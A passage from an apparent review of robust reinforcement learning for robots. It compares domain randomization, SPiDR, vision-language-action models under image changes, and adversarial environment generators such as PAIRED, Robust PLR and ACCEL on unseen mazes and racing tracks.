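In the humanoid task, the two policies with the highest returns stayed upright for the full 20 seconds in only about a quarter of episodes when commands arrived 20 to 80 milliseconds late. In the drawer task, domain randomization succeeded in 99.6% of episodes, about as often as SPiDR, a safety-limited method. But domain randomization exceeded the allowed strain on the arm's joints in every episode, while SPiDR stayed within the limit in 84%.

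Neither result counts against randomizing the physics as such, because SPiDR also does that, while adding a penalty where simulators with different physics predict different next states. The results show why a guarantee on return may not be enough. If the reward doesn't include strain on the joints, the adversaries in this subject aren't trained to cause it.

### Changed scenes

Observation budgets usually limit how much each number in an observation can change, but this measure describes some changes to camera images poorly. In a simulator, Chen and colleagues tested π0.5, a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. They had trained it on recordings of a two-armed robot inserting a battery into a computer mouse.

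At the largest changes tested, the model kept 95% of its normal performance under altered gravity but only 33% under image blur. The blur altered the images by 13%, while a change in brightness altered them about seven times as much and barely reduced performance. An observation budget based on the size of the change would therefore have wrongly ranked the brightness change as more harmful than the blur. For a policy like this one, a certificate for small changes in every pixel may provide little information about the changes most likely to cause failure.

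The gravity result needs careful interpretation because the score measures how closely the robot's joints follow a recorded demonstration, and it could stay high even if the robot dropped the battery. The model had no adversarial training, so this experiment shows which changes are harmful but not which training would help.

*RobustVLA* (2025) tested a defence for such models. The method trains the model by trial and error and penalizes outputs that change sharply with the input, much like the smoothness penalty for smaller networks. It improved resistance to five kinds of image change, including rotated and partly covered images. It also did better than all the methods compared with it when actions were noisy. This is some evidence that smoothness can accompany robustness to noisy actions in large models too, although the trial-and-error training may account for part of the gain.

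An earlier benchmark, *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), tested ATLA on scenes that changed in a more structured way. It offered more than 60 tasks in which the observations, actions, rewards or environment could change. In one, a robot opens a door whose distance and handle height vary together. In another, it lifts an object whose position and colour vary together, so an agent could wrongly learn that colour matters for lifting.

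RSC kept steadier rewards than ATLA in both tasks. RSC identifies which parts of the state affect the outcome and alters the others in its recorded experience, which breaks misleading links such as the one between colour and position. The result matches the predicted coverage, because small errors in each number can't move a door. However, the changes were also present during training, so the test doesn't show how either method would perform in a new kind of scene.

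### Environment generators on unseen mazes and tracks

Methods that generate environments have their own tests, usually on mazes or tracks the agent has never seen. In *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*, Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023) trained agents on sparse mazes with 25 blocks and tested them on 12 harder ones. They trained five agents with each method and ran each agent for 100 episodes per maze.

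| Method | Solved, average of 12 mazes | Solved, "Labyrinth" | Solved, "Maze" |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 24% | 27% | 0% |
| PAIRED with exploration bonus | 45% | 28% | 11% |
| PAIRED with exploration bonus and imitation | 59% | 77% | 26% |
| Robust PLR | 64% | 66% | 40% |

PAIRED did much worse than Robust PLR. Both have a minimax-regret guarantee at equilibrium, so the gap must come from how well each trains. Mediratta and colleagues found that PAIRED's adversary soon settled on a narrow range of levels. Adding a bonus for trying varied choices nearly doubled the share of mazes solved. Training the protagonist to imitate the antagonist as well brought PAIRED close to Robust PLR's result.

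Imitation without the bonus lowered the average to 18%. Having both agents imitate each other also worked less well in the mazes than having only the protagonist imitate, averaging 39% even with the bonus.

A car-racing game shows more clearly how far training can be from equilibrium. The adversary draws a track by placing 12 points. In theory, the protagonist ends up at least as good as the antagonist on every track, but it fell behind early and never caught up. The adversary could then earn its reward with ever simpler tracks that only the antagonist could drive. After 5 million steps, the protagonist still couldn't complete a simple circular track.

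With the exploration bonus and imitation in both directions, the same method did better than Robust PLR on tracks copied from real Formula 1 circuits. The most helpful repairs therefore differed between the two tasks, and a developer may have to find the right combination by trial and error.

ACCEL, from 2022, makes small random edits to hard levels instead of training a network to build them. In tests with up to 60 blocks per maze, the exploration bonus brought PAIRED's performance much closer to ACCEL's, and the two often did equally well on the hardest mazes. However, ACCEL trained for 400 million steps, compared with 250 million for PAIRED. For a two-legged robot walking over rough ground, ACCEL did better than both ordinary PAIRED and a version that used ACCEL's level editing.

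In 2025, a method by Monette and colleagues beat earlier ones in two of three environments. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a PAIRED agent that trained only in a small environment based on the game NetHack, but its performance also improved in larger sets of rooms with locked doors, monsters and lava.

These agents often succeeded outside the set that their guarantee would cover. The best version of PAIRED solved a dense labyrinth in 77% of episodes, even though a generator limited to 25 blocks can't build that maze. As with DR-SAC and weak motors, the range of changes in training poorly predicts where performance collapses. But these tests used new layouts, and none included a noisy sensor or a weak motor.

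### Environment generation compared with other adversaries

None of the studies above trained both a layout generator and an action or observation adversary on the same task and tested them under the same changes. RobustRLlib comes closest with an offline method called PLR-PVL. It trains three dynamics models on the same recordings, treats each model as a level, and learns from the prediction with the largest estimated loss of value, a common substitute for regret.

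The three models differ only in the random numbers used to train them, so they are three estimates of the same robot, whereas a maze generator produces distinct mazes. PLR-PVL is one of a group of offline methods that gained an average of 2.5 points over their base algorithm, compared with 3.8 for the offline observation adversary. The intervals overlap so much that the difference means little, and neither number measures performance on new layouts.

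The car-racing game would suit a comparison because both lines of research already use it. Chen and colleagues changed the car's shape, motor strength and grip, while Mediratta and colleagues changed the track. Testing both groups' agents under both kinds of change would show whether training on varied tracks helps an agent drive a car with poor grip, and whether training with false observations helps it on a new track.

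All of these comparisons took place in simulation. For the battery task, Chen and colleagues used logs from a real robot to judge how realistic their changes were. The logs showed a delay of 83 milliseconds and command errors of 0.020 radians, which correspond to the second of the four severity levels. The policy never ran on the real robot in these tests, so they don't measure how well performance in the simulator predicts performance on the robot.
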